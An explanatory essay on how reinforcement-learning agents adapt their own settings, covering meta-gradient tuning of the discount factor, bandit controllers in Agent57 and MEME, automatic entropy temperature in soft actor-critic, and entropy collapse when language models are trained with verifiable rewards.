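On later experience, the target under the reference discount is 10. The new estimate of 0.9 is too low by 9.1, so the derivative of the squared error with respect to the estimate is −2 × 9.1 = −18.2. Multiplying this by 1, the derivative of the estimate with respect to γ, gives a meta-gradient of −18.2. With a meta step of 0.001, γ rises by 0.0182, to 0.9182.

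If the later experience had shown that nothing of value lay ahead, the reference target would have been 0, the estimate of 0.9 would have been too high, and γ would have fallen by 0.0018. Over many updates, γ rises if looking further ahead makes the agent's predictions more accurate by the reference standard and falls if it makes them less accurate.

The example counts only the latest update, but the current weights also depend on the values that γ had in earlier ones. Tracking all of that exactly is expensive in a large network. Xu and colleagues approximate it with a decaying trace, z:

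z′ = μz + ∂f/∂η

The trace adds the effect of the latest update to μ times the trace's previous value. If two successive updates each contribute 1 and μ is 0.5, the trace is 1 and then 1.5. Xu and colleagues set μ to 0 in all their Atari experiments, so the agent considered only the latest update. A reviewer of their paper argued that zero is the correct value, because changing γ now cannot alter updates the agent has already made. On that view, a larger μ only adds momentum, and the paper has no experiment that shows whether momentum would help.

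For an agent that chooses actions, accurate estimates are only a means to high returns, so Xu and colleagues used a different test score. It measures whether the update made the policy more likely to choose actions that led to high returns under γ′.

### Signal and noise

Xu and colleagues first tried the method on a chain of ten steps. The agent received a reward of 0.1 from each odd-numbered state and a random reward from each even-numbered state. The random rewards averaged zero but were typically about ten times as large as the fixed ones. The expected total reward from the start is 0.5, but the noise in a single run has a standard deviation of about 2.2, so a learner that adds up all the rewards needs many runs to estimate that total accurately.

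In this experiment γ could take a different value in each state, and the reference discount was 1. The meta-gradient drove γ high in the signal states and low in the noise states. In a companion problem it found a similar alternating pattern for λ. These results show that the method can fit a discount to the structure of a task, but they are weaker evidence that it finds a sensible horizon. The same reviewer pointed out that a γ of zero in the second state also cuts off every later reward, so the first state's return would be just 0.1. Xu and colleagues responded, but the reviewer was not persuaded. Cutting off the return gives the agent a steady but wrong estimate, which may be a good tradeoff early in learning.

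A discount that varies from state to state would also be a poor candidate for a mood, for the same reason that a separate learning rate for every weight would be. But Xu and colleagues found no significant benefit from varying γ and λ by state, so in their main experiments they used one γ and one λ for the whole game.

### The trial on 57 Atari games

They added the method to IMPALA, a system in which many copies of an agent play at once while a central learner updates the network, and trained a separate agent on each of 57 Atari games for 200 million frames. Test episodes began either at a point taken from a person's game ("human starts") or after a random number of idle actions, as in training ("no-op starts"). The figures are median human-normalized scores over the 57 games, where 0% matches random play and 100% matches a human tester.

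| What the agent adapted | Human starts, γ′ = 0.99 | Human starts, γ′ = 0.995 | No-op starts, γ′ = 0.99 | No-op starts, γ′ = 0.995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 144.4% | 211.9% | 191.8% | 257.1% |
| λ only | 156.6% | 214.2% | 185.5% | 246.5% |
| γ only | 233.2% | 267.9% | 280.9% | 275.5% |
| γ and λ | 221.6% | 292.9% | 242.6% | 287.6% |

In the first two rows, γ stayed fixed at the value in the column heading. With human starts, in the 0.995 column, adapting γ raised the median from 211.9% to 267.9%, and adapting λ as well raised it to 292.9%. Adapting λ alone made little difference and slightly lowered the no-op scores.

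Much of the improvement over the original IMPALA came from tuning the fixed discount by hand. With human starts, raising the fixed γ from 0.99 to 0.995 added 67.5 points, and then letting γ adapt added another 56. With no-op starts, adapting γ added only about 18 points over a fixed γ of 0.995. Still, the method beat the best fixed discount that Xu and colleagues had found for the full set of games.

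The gain varied across games, and on some the adaptive agent did clearly worse than the baseline. The reviewer found it unsurprising that an adaptive γ beats a single constant on games that differ so much, and asked for a comparison with the best constant for each game. Xu and colleagues supplied further results on fixed discounts, which led the reviewer to recommend the paper. The method needed no extra game data because it used each stretch of experience for both learning and testing, but training ran about a third slower.

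### When the agent does not know its own discount

The network normally received the current γ as an additional input. Xu and colleagues also trained a version that adapted γ without giving it to the policy or the value estimates. With human starts and a reference of 0.995, this version's median score was 183%, compared with 267.9% for the full method and 211.9% for the agent that adapted nothing. In this case, at least, adjusting γ was worse than leaving it alone if the rest of the network could not take the change into account.

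Xu and colleagues blame value estimates that go out of date when γ changes. The reviewer doubted that this was the main reason, since γ does not change very fast, and suggested two others. The first is that the test uses returns under γ′ to evaluate a network that has learned under γ, and the network needs the input to adjust its estimates to γ′. The second is that learning to predict returns at more than one horizon helps train the network, whether or not γ ever settles on a better value. An additional experiment by Xu and colleagues largely satisfied the reviewer on this second point. The three explanations are compatible, and the fall to 183% doesn't by itself distinguish between them.

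The same change of γ helped an agent whose policy and estimates could respond to it and harmed one whose policy and estimates could not. This shows that the effect of changing a setting can depend heavily on how the rest of the system responds.

### What a meta-gradient cannot see

In the Atari trial, the test came after a single update and covered 20 steps. A choice of γ that makes the agent slightly worse for the next hundred updates and much better after that would fail nearly every such test, so the controller would move away from it. The test score includes estimates of later value, so it can account for rewards beyond the 20 steps, but only as far as those estimates are accurate.

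A meta-gradient may fail to raise γ for the corridor robot, whose estimates all start at zero. In the worked example, the derivative that drives γ was αV′, which is zero when V′ is zero, so γ does not change at the junction until value has spread back along thirty squares. Updates near the 10-point station would start raising γ sooner, but only if the robot still goes there. Once it has settled on the left turn, it collects no experience that could show the benefit of a longer horizon. A meta-gradient can improve how an agent learns from the experience it has, but it gives little help in deciding what experience to seek. Agent57 instead adjusts its discount with a bandit that rates each option by the score of whole episodes.

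A meta-gradient also requires a setting that can change smoothly. The number of steps an agent waits before using its own estimates must be a whole number, so it has no derivative, and the reviewer noted that the method cannot adjust it. (λ has much the same purpose and varies continuously.)

The reference discount, γ′, is a more basic limit, because people chose it. To find a good value, Xu and colleagues trained the baseline with four fixed discounts and obtained human-start medians of 144.4% at 0.99, 211.9% at 0.995, 208.5% at 0.998 and 114.9% at 0.999. The reviewer found this sensible but somewhat arbitrary, since the best constant for an ordinary agent need not be the best standard for an adaptive one. The agent can change how far ahead it looks while learning, but only to perform well at γ′ = 0.995, a standard that a person has to choose.

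### Self-tuning agents and learned update rules

In *A Self-Tuning Actor-Critic Algorithm*, Tom Zahavy and colleagues (2020) later extended the meta-gradient to all the differentiable settings in the agent's learning objective, including γ, λ and the weights that balance the objective's parts. Because more settings adapt at once, these agents are a better place than Xu and colleagues' to look for coordinated shifts, which an observer could check for by plotting each setting over training.

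Sebastian Flennerhag and colleagues (2022), in *Bootstrapped Meta-Learning*, addressed the short-sighted test. Their agent runs several updates beyond the one being judged and uses the result as a target. It then adjusts its settings so that the earlier update would have landed closer to that target. The settings thus reflect a longer stretch of learning, without the agent having to differentiate through every additional update. *Optimistic Meta-Gradients* (2023) connects this method to optimism, an optimization technique in which a learner acts on a prediction of its next gradient. It also shows that ordinary momentum is a special case of a meta-gradient and proves how fast meta-learning converges on a single task. It notes that very little theory exists for meta-gradients in general.

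The most ambitious systems replace the update rule itself. The corridor rule has a fixed form, and a controller can change only its α and γ. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020), Junhyuk Oh and colleagues replaced the rule with a neural network. The network takes in rewards and the agent's own predictions, and its output determines how the agent should change its policy and those predictions. Meta-gradients train the network over the lifetimes of many agents, and researchers can then use it on games it was not trained on. In 2025, Oh and a larger group published a more powerful version in *Nature*, under the title *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms*, and reported that the learned rule outperformed leading hand-designed rules on the Atari games.

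### Is gamma still a readable setting?

The newest algorithms for adapting learning rates, by Javed and Sutton and by Sharifnassab and colleagues, do not adjust the discount γ. The engineer sets it as a number that anyone can read, and it stays the same throughout training unless the engineer changes it.

Self-tuning agents have a γ that is readable and adaptive. Of the systems described here, these agents and the one by Xu and colleagues give the clearest examples of a single number that changes with experience and affects everything the agent learns.

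Systems with a learned update rule still use a discount, γ. In Oh and colleagues' first version it is one of the inputs to the rule network, and in the 2025 version it is part of the objective by which the researchers judge the rule. But how heavily the agent weighs a distant reward in a given update also depends on the network's weights and on the agent's recent experience. The rule could therefore shorten the agent's effective horizon after a run of failures without any change in γ. To find out whether it does, a researcher would have to delay rewards experimentally and measure how the agent's updates change, much as psychologists estimate a person's patience from a series of choices.

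## How do Agent57 and similar systems choose how much to explore and how far ahead to look?

A controller can also find good settings by trying them out. It picks a setting at the start of an episode, keeps it until the end, and uses the score to decide what to pick next time. An algorithm that does this is called a bandit, after the "one-armed bandits" in casinos. A gambler facing a row of slot machines with unknown odds has to divide her coins between the machine that has paid best so far and machines she has barely tried. The algorithm faces the same choice among its options, which are called arms.

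Agent57 and similar systems use a bandit algorithm to choose among options called arms, each of which sets how much the agent explores and how heavily it discounts future rewards. With one arm the agent might seek novelty and give little weight to distant rewards, and with another it might pursue the task's own rewards over a long horizon. A bandit needs no derivative, so it can choose settings that a meta-gradient method cannot, such as those that must be whole numbers. Its choices also affect what the agent experiences, because the agent visits different states under different arms. However, an engineer has to list the options in advance, and each trial takes a whole episode.

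### A choice between two arms

Suppose the delivery robot's controller chooses between two arms, one novelty-seeking and short-sighted, the other patient and exploiting. It has played the novelty-seeking arm four times, for an average return of 5 points, and the patient arm once, for 4.8. If it always chose the higher average, it might never play the patient arm again, after trying it for only one episode. A standard remedy, the upper confidence bound (UCB), adds a bonus to each arm's average. The bonus shrinks as N, the number of times that arm has been played, grows. In Agent57 the bonus is √(1/N).

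| Arm | Plays | Average return | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty-seeking, short-sighted | 4 | 5.0 | 0.5 | 5.5 |
| Patient, exploiting | 1 | 4.8 | 1.0 | 5.8 |

The patient arm has the higher total, 5.8 to 5.5, although its average is lower, so the controller plays it. If the arm earns 4.4, its average falls to 4.6 and its bonus to 0.71. Its total is then 5.31, and the controller returns to the novelty-seeking arm. If it earns 5.2 instead, its total is 5.71 and the controller plays it again.

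The bonus matters here because the averages are only 0.2 apart. In an Atari game with scores in the thousands, a bonus of at most 1 point would almost never change the choice. Badia and colleagues don't describe rescaling the scores, but on a fixed share of episodes their controller ignores the totals and picks an arm at random. In high-scoring games, the controller probably tries neglected arms mostly through these random picks.

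### Letting old evidence lapse

Ordinary UCB assumes that each option's average reward stays the same, but these averages change as an agent learns. Looking far ahead helps little until the agent knows where the rewards are, and then it helps a lot. Seeking novelty may be more useful early in training and less useful later.

Suppose the novelty-seeking arm has averaged 5 points over 100 episodes. The robot has now seen the whole corridor, and the arm starts to earn only 3 points per episode. After ten such episodes, its lifetime average is still 4.82, just above the patient arm's 4.8. A controller with a sliding window computes its averages and play counts from only the most recent episodes. With a window of ten episodes, it would put the novelty-seeking arm's average at 3.

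The window also leads the controller to retry arms it has neglected. An arm with four plays in the window has a bonus of 0.5. If the controller stops playing it and three of those plays drop out of the window, the bonus rises to 1. The classic UCB formula has a term that slowly raises a neglected arm's bonus as time passes. Agent57's simpler formula omits this term, so only the window and the random picks bring neglected arms back.

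Lengthening the window makes the estimates steadier but slower to adapt, so they may be out of date. Choosing a learning rate involves the same tradeoff.

### What should count as a good episode?

The controller is supposed to help the agent learn, and a high-scoring episode is not necessarily an instructive one. A robot that reaches the 1-point station for the thousandth time scores a point and learns nothing. Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019), in *Adapting Behaviour for Learning Progress*, define what the controller would ideally measure:

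learning progress = V(θ + Δθ) − V(θ)

Here θ is the agent's weights, Δθ is the change that an episode makes to them, and V(θ) is the learned policy's average return from the start of the task. If learning from an episode raises that average from 5.0 to 5.2, the learning progress is 0.2. Learning progress depends on the learner as well as the episode, since an expert may learn nothing from an experience that teaches a beginner a lot.

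Measuring improvement directly would mean stopping after every episode to test the new policy, probably many times because scores are noisy. Schaul and colleagues instead use the episode's total points as a stand-in, mainly because some unusually high-scoring episodes tend to come before a policy improves. The robot may first reach the 10-point station by luck and need more training to get there reliably, but the high score is an early sign of improvement. The researchers also have the agent replay experiences with large prediction errors more often, which directs some of its learning toward what it has not yet mastered.

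A bandit can choose less well when it uses a stand-in for learning progress instead of the true value. Schaul and colleagues built a maze of 96 positions in which they could calculate learning progress exactly. When the agent learned as it went, a bandit that used the exact value came close to the best fixed way of behaving, whereas bandits that used a stand-in had more trouble. Total points are least helpful as a stand-in when no arm has scored yet. In a game such as *Montezuma's Revenge*, every early episode may end with zero points, which gives the controller no basis for preferring one arm over another.

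### Five settings that change only behavior

The controller in this work adjusts five settings and holds each one fixed for a whole episode.

| Setting | What it changes |
|---|---|
| Temperature | How closely the agent's choices follow the differences between its estimates |
| Flat randomness (ε) | How often it ignores the estimates altogether |
| Action biases | Which actions get a fixed advantage, such as a robot that leans left |
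| Repetition | The chance of repeating the previous action; at 0.75, runs last four actions on average |
| Optimism | How much weight good possible outcomes get relative to bad ones |

Optimism requires an agent to estimate a range of possible returns for each action. Suppose going left always returns 6, and going right returns 0 or 10 with equal probability. Going right gives 5 on average, so a neutral agent goes left, but a sufficiently optimistic one goes right.

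All five settings affect how the agent collects experience, so it could behave optimistically without its estimates becoming optimistic. The settings do not change its discount factor or learning rate, and they do not apply when the researchers test the learned policy.

The bandit picks each option with a probability proportional to its estimated chance of beating the recent average score. The estimate is (½ + wins)/(1 + plays), where a win is an episode that scored at least the recent average. An option with two wins in three plays gets 0.625, an untried one gets 0.5, and one with no wins in four plays gets 0.1. If these are the only options, the bandit picks them 51%, 41% and 8% of the time. It keeps using several options rather than settling on one, because several ways of behaving may produce useful experience.

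The bandit also adjusts the length of its window, so an engineer doesn't have to guess how quickly old evidence stops being useful. The window grows by one episode at a time unless a slightly shorter one would have predicted the latest score better, in which case it shrinks by up to 2%.

Each setting has its own small bandit. With three settings of four values each, a single bandit would need 64 arms, one for each combination, while three separate bandits need only 12 in total. Adaptation is much faster as a result, although each bandit's payoffs now shift whenever the others select different values. No mechanism coordinates the settings, so if randomness and repetition rise at the same time, it is because higher values of each have scored well.

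### Adaptive behavior against a good constant

Schaul and colleagues ran most of their Atari experiments on 15 games, with at least five runs of each variant. The best fixed setting differed from game to game, and choosing one after the first tenth of training would often have led to much worse performance by the end. For each kind of setting, the bandit did about as well as one of the best fixed choices.

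Across all 57 games, a bandit choosing among 60 combinations reached a median human-normalized score of 113% (±2), while a fixed setting with values common in the literature reached 118% (±6). The bandit thus roughly matched a well-tuned fixed setting, and it needs less tuning. When Schaul and colleagues gave it a carelessly chosen list of options, it soon stopped using the harmful ones, whereas an agent that picked from the same list at random usually did much worse.

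Some evidence suggests that changing a setting during training helps in itself. In a few games, which the paper describes as cherry-picked, the bandit did better than every fixed setting the researchers tested. It also reproduced some common engineering practices without being instructed to. It sometimes reduced randomness over training, much like the hand-designed schedule for DQN, an early Atari agent. In *Seaquest*, it favoured certain actions early on and later dropped the bias.

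### Agent57's novelty reward

Agent57's controller changes what the agent values as well as how it behaves. Agent57 builds on an earlier agent, Never Give Up (NGU), and uses its novelty reward. This reward for reaching a screen is the product of two numbers, one for novelty within the episode and one for novelty over all of training.

To measure novelty within an episode, the agent keeps a memory that starts each episode empty. A screen unlike anything in the memory earns a high reward, and the reward drops quickly as similar screens accumulate. The agent compares screens only by features that matter for what it can control. If it compared whole screens, an agent in a busy city could collect novelty rewards by standing still while traffic and pedestrians changed the view, an example Badia and colleagues give in DeepMind's announcement of the agent.

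The agent measures novelty over training with a network that learns to predict the output of a second network, which has random, fixed weights. The predictions are poor for screens the agent has rarely seen and improve as the screens become familiar. The agent converts the prediction error into a multiplier between 1 and 5, which it applies to the reward for novelty within the episode. A screen the agent has never seen before can therefore earn up to five times as much as one that is new only to the current episode. Because the multiplier is never below 1, familiar screens still earn the within-episode reward.

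### Thirty-two ways to play

The agent learns 32 policies at once, each with its own intrinsic reward weight, β, and discount factor, γ. In Atari, the agent chooses an action every four frames, or 15 times a second, so dividing an effective horizon in actions by 15 gives its length in seconds of playing time.

| Policy | Intrinsic reward weight (β) | Discount factor (γ) | Effective horizon | Playing time |
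|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most patient | 0 | 0.9999 | 10,000 steps | 11 minutes |
| Eighth in the series | close to 0 | 0.997 | 333 steps | 22 seconds |
| Most curious | 0.3 | 0.99 | 100 steps | 7 seconds |

The first eight policies differ mainly in how far ahead they look. Across the rest, curiosity rises as the horizon shortens. Badia and colleagues paired high curiosity with short horizons because novelty rewards arrive at nearly every step, while points in a game may be rare. A curious policy can therefore learn from the next few seconds, but a policy that pursues points may have to connect an action with a result minutes later.

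None of Agent57's arms combines strong curiosity with a long horizon, so the controller cannot choose that combination even if it would work best. According to some theories, moods shift several aspects of the mind together. Agent57's curiosity and horizon also shift together, but only because its designers tied them to each other.

One pair of networks serves all 32 policies and receives the current policy's number as an input. The agent can switch from a seven-second horizon to an eleven-minute one between episodes without relearning its estimates, provided it has trained both policies.

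The agent has two networks because a single network had trouble representing rewards of very different sizes. One network estimates future points and the other estimates future novelty. The agent multiplies the novelty estimate by β and adds it to the points estimate. In the room with one coin, NGU's single network increasingly failed to learn the simple policy of fetching the coin as the researchers raised the largest β. With separate networks, the agent worked with a much wider range of β values. The change also helped in *Surround*, where a player can either trap the opponent and score or keep wandering through new positions. NGU scored no better than random play there with one network, but was nearly perfect with two.

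### One episode under the controller

Agent57 collects experience with 256 actors, copies of the agent that play separate copies of the game. Each actor has its own bandit, which picks one of the 32 policies for the actor to follow throughout an episode. The actor sends its experience to a shared store, which a central learner uses to train the networks. When the episode ends, the bandit receives the total points scored, with no discount or novelty reward applied.

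The payoff is undiscounted, so a policy cannot score higher merely because its γ is larger. The payoff also excludes novelty. Otherwise, a policy with a large β could get the highest score while ignoring the game.

The actors need separate bandits because they also differ in how often they act at random, from 40% of the time down to about 0.03%. The best policy for an actor that keeps stumbling may not be the best for one that plays almost exactly as it intends. Each actor's bandit looks back over 160 episodes and picks at random half the time. With 32 arms, that is an average of only five plays per arm. (A table of settings in the same paper gives a window of 90 episodes.)

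A separate evaluator measures how well the agent plays and adds nothing to the shared store. Its bandit has a much longer window (3,600 episodes) and picks at random only 1% of the time. The evaluator spends five episodes training this bandit, then five playing the policy with the best average, and reports the scores from the second five. A shorter window suits the actors, which have to keep sampling a range of behaviour, but the evaluator needs the longer one to identify the best policy reliably.

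Badia and colleagues point out that the controller also affects what data the agent learns from, because it picks the policies the actors play. This creates a feedback loop in Agent57. If patient policies score well, the actors play them more often, the learner trains on them more, and they may score better still, while curious policies get less training. The random picks limit this effect by keeping every policy in training.

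### What the bandit added

Agent57 was the first deep reinforcement-learning agent to beat the human baseline on all 57 Atari games. MuZero, a DeepMind agent that plans ahead with a learned model of the game, had a higher median score but failed completely on a few games. The last column gives the score at the 5th percentile, which shows how each agent did on its worst games.

| Agent | Games above human | Median score | 5th percentile |
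|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2 (original) | 52 | 1,936% | 50% |
| R2D2 (Retrace) | 52 | 1,458% | 48% |
| R2D2 (bandit) | 54 | 2,358% | 93% |
| NGU | 51 | 1,360% | 64% |
| Agent57 | 57 | 1,933% | 117% |
| MuZero | 51 | 2,382% | 0.03% |

R2D2 (Retrace) is the earlier agent R2D2 with Agent57's method of learning from stored experience. Badia and colleagues added a bandit to this agent that chose only the discount factor, with no novelty reward. The number of games above the human baseline rose from 52 to 54, and the median score rose from 1,458% to 2,358%.

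This is good evidence that the package helped, but it overstates the bandit's contribution. The original R2D2 already had a median of 1,936%, so the improvement over the stronger baseline was about 420 points rather than 900. The version with a bandit also learned policies for several horizons at once, which could help train the network whichever policy the controller picked. The comparison doesn't include a version that learned the same policies and picked among them at random, which would have separated the two effects.

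NGU does pick among its policies at random, so it provides a closer test. Adding a bandit to NGU with two networks raised its average score on ten especially difficult games, with each game capped at the human level, but by less than adding a bandit to R2D2 did. Judging by the individual scores, much of NGU's gain seems to have come from *Skiing*, where the average rose from −19,818, worse than random play, to −4,279, slightly better than the human score of −4,337. Uncapped scores fell in some other games, from 44,771 to 17,254 in *Solaris* and from 11,540 to 7,967 in *Montezuma's Revenge*. Each average comes from only three runs, and in some games the scores varied a lot between runs.

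*Skiing* also shows that a long horizon can slow learning. Agent57 passed the human baseline on 51 games within its first 5 billion frames but needed 78 billion, or about 41 years of play, to pass it on *Skiing*. Badia and colleagues explain that a high discount factor makes returns vary more, so the agent needs more data. The simpler solution, R2D2 with the discount factor γ fixed at 0.9999, did nearly as well on this game. They write that it beat the human baseline, although its average score in their table, −4,596, falls just short.

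### Which policies the controller preferred

Badia and colleagues tracked which policy had the best average score in the evaluator's bandit during training. In *Skiing*, a policy with a high discount factor took the lead early and kept it. In *Hero*, the leading policies generally combined high curiosity with a short horizon throughout training. The bandit counts only points, so seeking novelty must have been a good way to score.

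In *Gravitar*, *Beam Rider*, *Crazy Climber* and *Jamesbond*, the controller tended to choose exploratory, short-sighted policies at first and more exploitative, far-sighted ones later. Badia and colleagues had expected this shift, because exploring helps an agent that knows nothing about a game but wastes time once the agent has explored it.

In *Skiing* and *Hero*, the controller found a good value and kept it, as an engineer would when tuning an agent. The results from *Gravitar* and *Beam Rider* are better evidence that the best value changes with experience, but they don't establish that the change improved the final score. That would require a comparison with an agent that used the later policy from the start.

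The bandit compares arms with each other, so a general rise or fall in scores has no lasting effect on its choice. If a game becomes harder and every policy earns 3 points less, the ranking is the same as before once the window contains only new episodes. Until then, the policy in frequent use looks worst, because more of its average comes from the bad episodes. A losing streak therefore tends to push the agent away from its current policy, whether that means from patience to curiosity or the reverse. A low mood, by contrast, is supposed to push a person in a more or less consistent direction, though theorists disagree about which.

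### The 2022 successor

*Human-level Atari 200x faster* (Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues, 2022) introduced MEME, an agent designed to match Agent57's results with far less experience. MEME beat the human baseline on all 57 games within 390 million frames, or about 75 days of play. Like Agent57, it uses a bandit to choose a policy for each episode, but most of the details are different.

MEME has 16 policies, compared with Agent57's 32, with discounts from 0.97 to 0.9997, or effective horizons from 33 steps to about 3,300. One central bandit pools the scores of all the actors but picks a policy for each actor separately at the start of an episode, which makes it harder to say that the actors share one mood. The bandit reduces the weight of each past episode by 0.1% with every new one, so an episode counts for about half as much after 700 others. Agent57's bandit instead counts each episode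 in full until it drops out of a window of recent episodes.

MEME's most important change for the controller may be in how the policies learn. Agent57 trains each policy only on the episodes it produced, whereas MEME trains all 16 policies on every episode, with extra weight on the one that produced it. A policy that the bandit rarely picks therefore keeps improving, and the bandit's picks have less influence on which policies become good. Kapturowski and colleagues report that the bandit's settings "did not seem to be very important" and suggest this shared training as a possible reason, but they did not investigate it.

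The bandit's contribution to MEME's speed is unknown. Kapturowski and colleagues removed their main innovations one at a time, on eight games, and found that performance fell most without a method for stabilizing fast updates to the value estimates. They list no such test for the bandit, which came from earlier work. The reduction from 78 billion frames to 390 million is therefore not evidence of better control of curiosity and horizon.

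### Choosing a learning rate with a bandit

A bandit can judge a way of behaving by the episode it produces, but this works badly for a learning rate, because if the robot learns quickly during one episode, the benefit or harm appears in later episodes, when the controller may have picked a different rate. Schaul and colleagues say their method cannot tune learning rates, though an approach that trains a population of agents in parallel can.

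Laroche and Féraud (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Selection*, avoided the problem by running four learners side by side, with learning rates of 0.5, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 and separate value estimates. Before each episode, a bandit chose one learner to control the agent, and afterwards all four learned from what had happened. The bandit therefore only had to identify which learner's estimates were currently the most useful.

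The agent had to collect fruit from the four corners of a five-by-five grid. Each fruit was worth 1 point on average, with random noise about as large as the reward. The bandit's payoff was the time the agent took to collect all four fruits. Its window covered the most recent half of its picks, so the window grew during training.

The bandit first favoured the learner with a rate of 0.5, which spread information about the fruit through its estimates quickly. It then moved to 0.01, which was less sensitive to the noise, and finally to 0.001. Over a million episodes, this sequence saved an average of half a step per episode compared with the best fixed rate, 0.1, and two steps compared with the worst, 0.001. The bandit also did better than a rate that fell on a fixed schedule. It needed fewer than 21 steps per episode after 100,000 episodes, while the schedule still needed slightly more than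 21 after a million.

The half-step gain is small, but it comes from 3,000 runs, and the bandit beat a constant that the researchers could identify only in hindsight. The same paper reports a larger improvement on the Atari game *Q\*bert*, where the bandit chose among six learners with neural networks of different sizes. That result comes from a single run, and Laroche and Féraud warn that it could be due to chance.

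In the fruit experiment, each learner kept a fixed learning rate, and the bandit changed which learner was in control. To an observer, the agent would seem to become a slower and steadier learner with age, although it still contained a fast learner that overreacted to every noisy reward and whose estimates it no longer acted on. The method also needs four times as much learning for each experience, which takes little computation for a table of 270 states but a lot for a large network.

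### Are such controllers still in use?

MEME, one of the strongest general Atari agents in 2022, still used a bandit. It is harder to establish how much the design has been used since then. The learning-rate algorithms from 2025 and 2026, such as Swift-Sarsa, use no bandit and require the engineer to set the discount.

These algorithms are for a different kind of learning, so they are not evidence that bandit controllers have failed. Agent57 plays thousands of separate episodes on hundreds of copies of a game, which gives a bandit plenty of scores to compare. An agent that learns from one continuous stream of experience, as in Swift-Sarsa's test problem, has no episode scores. A bandit could still score equal-length stretches of the stream, but the results of a choice made in one stretch might not appear until the next.

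## How is exploration held at a target level?

A third kind of controller measures how random the agent's choices are, rather than using its scores. If the choices become less random than a level the designers set, the controller makes randomness more rewarding. If they become more random, it makes randomness less rewarding or stops intervening.

The usual measure of randomness is policy entropy. For one state, it is the sum of −p ln p over the available actions, where p is the probability that the agent takes that action.

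| Chance of left | Chance of right | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.69 |
| 90% | 10% | 0.33 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.06 |
| 100% | 0% | 0 |

Two actions allow an entropy of at most 0.69. With four equally likely actions the entropy is 1.39.

### Why entropy falls too early

Suppose the delivery robot turns left 90% of the time. Its learning rule makes an action more likely if the action has a positive advantage, meaning it turned out better than the robot's average from that state. If a left turn does well and its probability rises to 95%, entropy falls from 0.33 to 0.20. If a right turn does well and its probability rises from 10% to 20%, entropy rises to 0.50. But the robot turns right only 10% of the time, so it has few chances to make the update that raises entropy.

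*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models, describes the result as a feedback loop. Reinforcing successful actions narrows the agent's choices, so it finds fewer new successes, and further reinforcement narrows its choices again. Some decline in entropy is desirable, since a robot that knows the best route should take it, but it becomes a problem if entropy nears zero before the robot has properly tried the alternatives.

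### The automatic temperature of soft actor-critic

Soft actor-critic is an algorithm used mainly to control robots and simulated bodies. The agent maximizes its reward plus a bonus for randomness:

reward + c × entropy

Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, call the coefficient c the temperature. In the policy update, it has the same role as the temperature in softmax selection. It also changes the values the agent learns, because future bonuses count toward the return. The agent therefore values a state more if it can act randomly from there while losing little reward.

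A good value of c is hard to choose in advance because it depends on the size of the rewards. The robot splits its choices 90 to 10 when the gap between its two estimates is about 2.2 times c, so a gap of 0.5 requires a c of 0.23 and a gap of 5 requires a c of 2.3. The gap differs between tasks and changes as the agent improves. In the method of Haarnoja and colleagues, the designer therefore chooses a level of entropy, and the algorithm finds the value of c that produces it.

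They start from a constrained problem, which is to find the policy with the highest return whose average entropy, H, is at least a target, H̄. A standard technique for such problems, the Lagrange multiplier, puts a price on falling short. The expression becomes

return + c(H − H̄)

The agent changes its policy to make this expression as large as possible, and changes c, which can't go below zero, to make it as small as possible. When entropy is below the target, the bracket is negative and a higher c makes the expression smaller, so c rises. When entropy is above the target, c falls. The derivative with respect to c is just H − H̄, so a small step downhill gives the update

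c ← c + step size × (H̄ − H)

Suppose the robot faces four-way junctions, with a target entropy of 1.0, a measured entropy of 0.6, a coefficient of 0.2 and a step size of 0.1. The new coefficient is 0.2 + 0.1 × (1.0 − 0.6) = 0.24. If entropy then rises to 0.8, still below the target, the coefficient rises again to 0.26. If entropy next overshoots to 1.3, the coefficient drops to 0.23. The coefficient stays constant only when entropy equals the target, so its current value reflects a running total of past shortfalls and excesses.

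The target applies to entropy averaged over states, so the robot can choose almost at random where several corridors look equally good and still be nearly deterministic where one is clearly better. Haarnoja and colleagues rejected a fixed entropy for every state because it would prevent this.

The designer still has to supply the target, which *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, lists as a hyperparameter. Haarnoja and colleagues set it to minus the number of action dimensions, which is −6 for a simulated cheetah with six. (Entropy can be negative when actions vary continuously. A value of −1 for one dimension is as random as an even choice over about a fifth of the permitted range.)

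They compared this version with one whose coefficient was tuned separately for each task, running each version five times on simulated control tasks. They report that automatic adjustment worked well on every task and practically removed the need for tuning. A four-legged robot also learned to walk using the algorithm in about two hours of real-world training. That trial did not include a fixed coefficient for comparison, so it provides little evidence about the controller itself.

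### Entropy collapse in language models

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token counts as an action. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks the model's final answer to a mathematics or coding problem, and training makes the tokens of correct answers more likely. For a language model, policy entropy is the average randomness of its token choices.

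In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 11 models from four families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, without doing anything to preserve entropy. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the improvement in performance came in the first 200 of 2,400 training steps. After 800 steps, both figures were above 93%. Researchers call this early fall entropy collapse.

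Cui and colleagues found that a simple curve fits the relation between entropy H and performance R:

R = −a exp(H) + b

The constants a and b depend on the model and the training data. With a at 0.1 and b at 0.6, for example, accuracy would be 33% at an entropy of 1, 44% at 0.5 and 50% at zero. The last figure, b − a, is the maximum, because entropy cannot fall below zero. For the Qwen2.5 family, a curve fitted to the first 36 steps predicted performance over the next 200 with a typical error of 0.9 percentage points in mathematics and 1.2 in coding. Cui and colleagues compared three training algorithms on only one model, and all three gave the same curve.

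This is impressive as prediction but weaker as evidence about causes. Entropy and performance both change fast at first and then level off, so a curve could link them closely even if preserving entropy did nothing for performance. Cui and colleagues also say the relation may not be universal, since work with other models or data from other sources found different patterns.

*On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025) shows that the policy gradient, which drives the updates, can be no larger than twice the entropy. A model with almost no entropy therefore hardly learns from new rewards, whether it has stopped exploring too early or has found the best answers.

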